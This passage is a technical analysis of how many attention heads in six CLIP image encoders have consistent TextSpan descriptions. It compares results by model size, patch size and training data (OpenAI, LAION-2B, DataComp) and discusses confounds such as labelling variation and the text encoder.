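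Excluding the broad labels strengthens the evidence for an effect of model size. In the last four layers, 21% of the heads in the large models still qualify, compared with 11% in the small ones, and the p-value falls to about 0.01. The advantage of OpenCLIP's data nearly disappears, at 16% against 14%.

Comparing the same fraction of each network again removes most of the difference between model sizes. In the last sixth of the layers, 21% of heads in the large models and 20% in the small ones have a perfect score and a specific label. The small models have a lower share in the last four layers because these include layers 8 and 9 of a 12-layer network, where few heads meet both criteria. The representation there may be less developed than in layers 20 and 21 of a 24-layer network.

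Layers in ViT-B and ViT-L/14 can be matched by how many layers follow them or by their fractional depth, and it isn't obvious which is fairer. Layer 8 of ViT-B and layer 20 of ViT-L/14 each have three layers after them, so their heads can influence the output indirectly to a similar extent. Matching by remaining layers makes sense if that indirect influence makes the descriptions less clear, while matching by fraction makes more sense if a head's role depends on how much processing comes before it. Scores for every layer of both designs would show where specialization begins.

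### What else changes with size

The models differ in patch size as well as network size. OpenAI's two ViT-B models partly separate these factors, because they have the same number of layers and heads but different patch sizes. The number of perfect scores rises from 8 with 49 patches per image to 10 with 196, too small a change to interpret. Comparing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 is the better test of network size, because the number of patches changes less, from 196 to 256. The combined share of perfect scores rises from 24% to 29% between those two models, with a p-value of about 0.4.

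Each CLIP model also has its own text encoder, and TextSpan compares the heads with the vectors that this encoder produces. A better text encoder might separate "woven fabric" from "quilted fabric" more cleanly and so lead to a more uniform list, even if the image heads were no more specialized. The scores therefore depend on both encoders. Comparing the heads by their nearest-neighbour images would avoid this problem because it involves no text.

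Madasu and colleagues also found that removing specialized heads usually does less damage in the larger models, which they attribute to redundancy. A model with more specialized heads may therefore have several that share the same role.

### The DataComp model

Madasu and colleagues cite the two ViT-B/32 models as evidence that the composition of the training data affects how many interpretable heads a model has. The published versions of the DataComp model are further reason to suspect that the one in the study had far less training than OpenAI's.

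Hugging Face's *OpenCLIP DataComp*, a catalogue of published models, lists three candidates. Judging by their names, two processed 13 billion and 34 billion image-text samples during training, and the third, from DataComp's medium scale, processed 128 million. OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results* lists an ImageNet accuracy of 69.2% for the 13-billion-sample version, compared with 63.0% for another ViT-B/32 that the page describes as matching OpenAI's.

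A model that good should not lose badly to OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on most tests, yet the one in the study does:

| Test | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | DataComp ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 84.01% | 41.66% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 69.09% | 34.06% |
| Country-211 (countries) | 17.16% | 4.43% |
| Oxford-Pets (breeds) | 50.07% | 26.48% |

The medium-scale version fits these results much better, although an evaluation error could also have lowered the scores. If the study used that version, its model saw about 1% as many samples as OpenAI's, which trained on 400 million image-text pairs 32 times.

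Its share of perfect scores is then surprising, since it would mean that a barely trained network has more consistent heads than a fully trained one. Heads might specialize early in training, before the model becomes accurate. But seven of its 11 perfect scores belong to heads labelled "Objects" or "Subjects", and the model comes last on both versions of the "at least 3" measure. The perfect scores may therefore reflect the labels more than the heads. Either way, comparing the pair can't show the effect of DataComp's data selection.

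### The two LAION models and OpenAI's

This leaves ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 for comparing training data. The two ViT-L/14 models have similar accuracy and differ most clearly of any pair of the same design. With GPT-4o as the judge, 84% of the heads in LAION's model have at least three fitting descriptions, compared with 66% in OpenAI's. That difference has a p-value of 0.014, but this doesn't account for the many other possible comparisons. The two ViT-B/16 models show no such difference, with 77% for LAION's and 79% for OpenAI's.

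According to OpenCLIP, LAION's ViT-L/14 processed 32 billion samples during training, about two and a half times as many as OpenAI's. LAION-2B also contains almost six times as many distinct pairs as OpenAI's collection. The extra consistency could come from longer training, more varied captions or the way LAION filtered its pairs.

The effect of model size may also depend on the training data. Cherti and colleagues found that doubling the computing cuts ImageNet error by about 10% for OpenAI's models and 7% for OpenCLIP's, although the designs are the same, so a trend with size in one family may not hold in the other. Similarly, the consistency score for heads rises from LAION's ViT-B/16 to its ViT-L/14 at every threshold, but it does not rise steadily across OpenAI's models.

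The pool of candidate sentences may also give LAION's ViT-L/14 an advantage. Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to this model, and if its head descriptions prompted them to extend the pool, the other five models were described with sentences chosen for a different network. Their account does not rule this out. It would help explain why LAION's ViT-L/14 leads in every column, but not why OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores below OpenAI's ViT-B models at the lower thresholds.

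One could test this by writing a new pool without looking at any model's output and rescoring all six models, or by extending the original pool separately for each model, using the same procedure and number of new sentences each time.

### Which properties appear in which models

The labels of the heads with a perfect score differ considerably between models:

| Model | Places | Colours | Other specific labels | Broad labels |
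|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 2 | 1 | None | 5 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 1 | 3 | None | 7 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | Animals, settings (2), creative, stylistic | 3 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 3 | 1 | Artwork, aesthetics, themes | 6 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 9 | 1 | Animals, expressions | 4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 4 | 4 | Animals, people, nature, landscapes, patterns, shapes, letters | 6 |

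Colour and place are the only specific properties for which all six models have a head with a perfect score. Each model also has a colour head with a perfect score in its final layer. This consistency is hard to attribute to the training data, though the pool has many sentences about colours and places, which makes these heads easier to find.

Shape looks much less general. Only LAION's ViT-L/14 has a shape head with a perfect score, and Gandelsman and colleagues chose that head as an example. This model is also the only one with a perfectly scoring letter head, though LAION's ViT-B/16 has a letter head and a number head that score 3. The counting head in Gandelsman and colleagues' main table, L23.H10, is not in any of the published label lists for LAION's ViT-L/14, so it scored 2 or 4.

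The lists omit the 130 heads, out of 320, that scored 2 or 4. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 could have a shape or counting head among the 24 left out of its lists, so a missing label is weak evidence that a model lacks a head for that property.

The two large models differ more in the variety of their heads with perfect scores than in the number. Nine of the 12 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 concern places, whereas the 15 in LAION's cover nine labels. OpenAI's model is also better at recognizing countries, with 31.91% accuracy on Country-211 against 26.41% for LAION's, which fits its larger number of place heads. The pattern doesn't hold for ViT-B/16, where LAION's model has three place heads with perfect scores to OpenAI's one but lower accuracy on the same test.

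Art and photography are more prominent in the small models. Of the 14 heads that score 3 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, eight have labels such as "Artwork", "Styles" or "Photography". Seven of those eight are in layers 8 and 9, so it is again hard to tell whether the difference comes from the size of the model or the depth of its last four layers.

Some of the differences come from labelling alone. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the 2024 study labels L10.H5 "animals" and L11.H8 "environment", while the later study labels them "Subjects" and "Effects". Because labels for the same head can vary this much, small differences in the number of heads per property are weak evidence that models differ.

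Heads with the same number in different models do not necessarily have the same role. L11.H7 is labelled "Colors" in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 but "Objects" in LAION's, because separate training runs need not place the same role in the same position. Matching heads between models would require comparing their outputs on the same images.

### Larger and newer encoders

The Waterbirds experiment showed that ViT-H/14, which is larger than any of the six models, also has place heads. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger share of its heads specialize than in the smaller models.

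Besides CLIP, Basile and colleagues studied BLIP (which also trains on images and text), a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and DINOv2. They report that the link between specialized heads and performance holds across vision-language models of different sizes, training data and objectives. Their evidence concerns how useful individual heads are for classification, so it supports the view that many networks have specialized heads. Unlike the CCS, it doesn't test whether specialization grows with size.

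Encoders have also improved since the six models came out. OpenCLIP lists an ImageNet accuracy of 82.0% for a version of Google's SigLIP, compared with 75.3% for LAION's ViT-L/14. SigLIP is trained with a loss that scores each image-text pair separately. Its image encoder has no class token, and a final attention layer combines the patches into one vector, so the sum of head outputs at the class token can't be used unchanged. To apply TextSpan, researchers would have to trace each head's output at every patch through that final layer, weighted by the attention the patch receives there. The resulting scores would be comparable with those of the six CLIP models only if the candidate sentences, the labelling procedure and the judge were the same.
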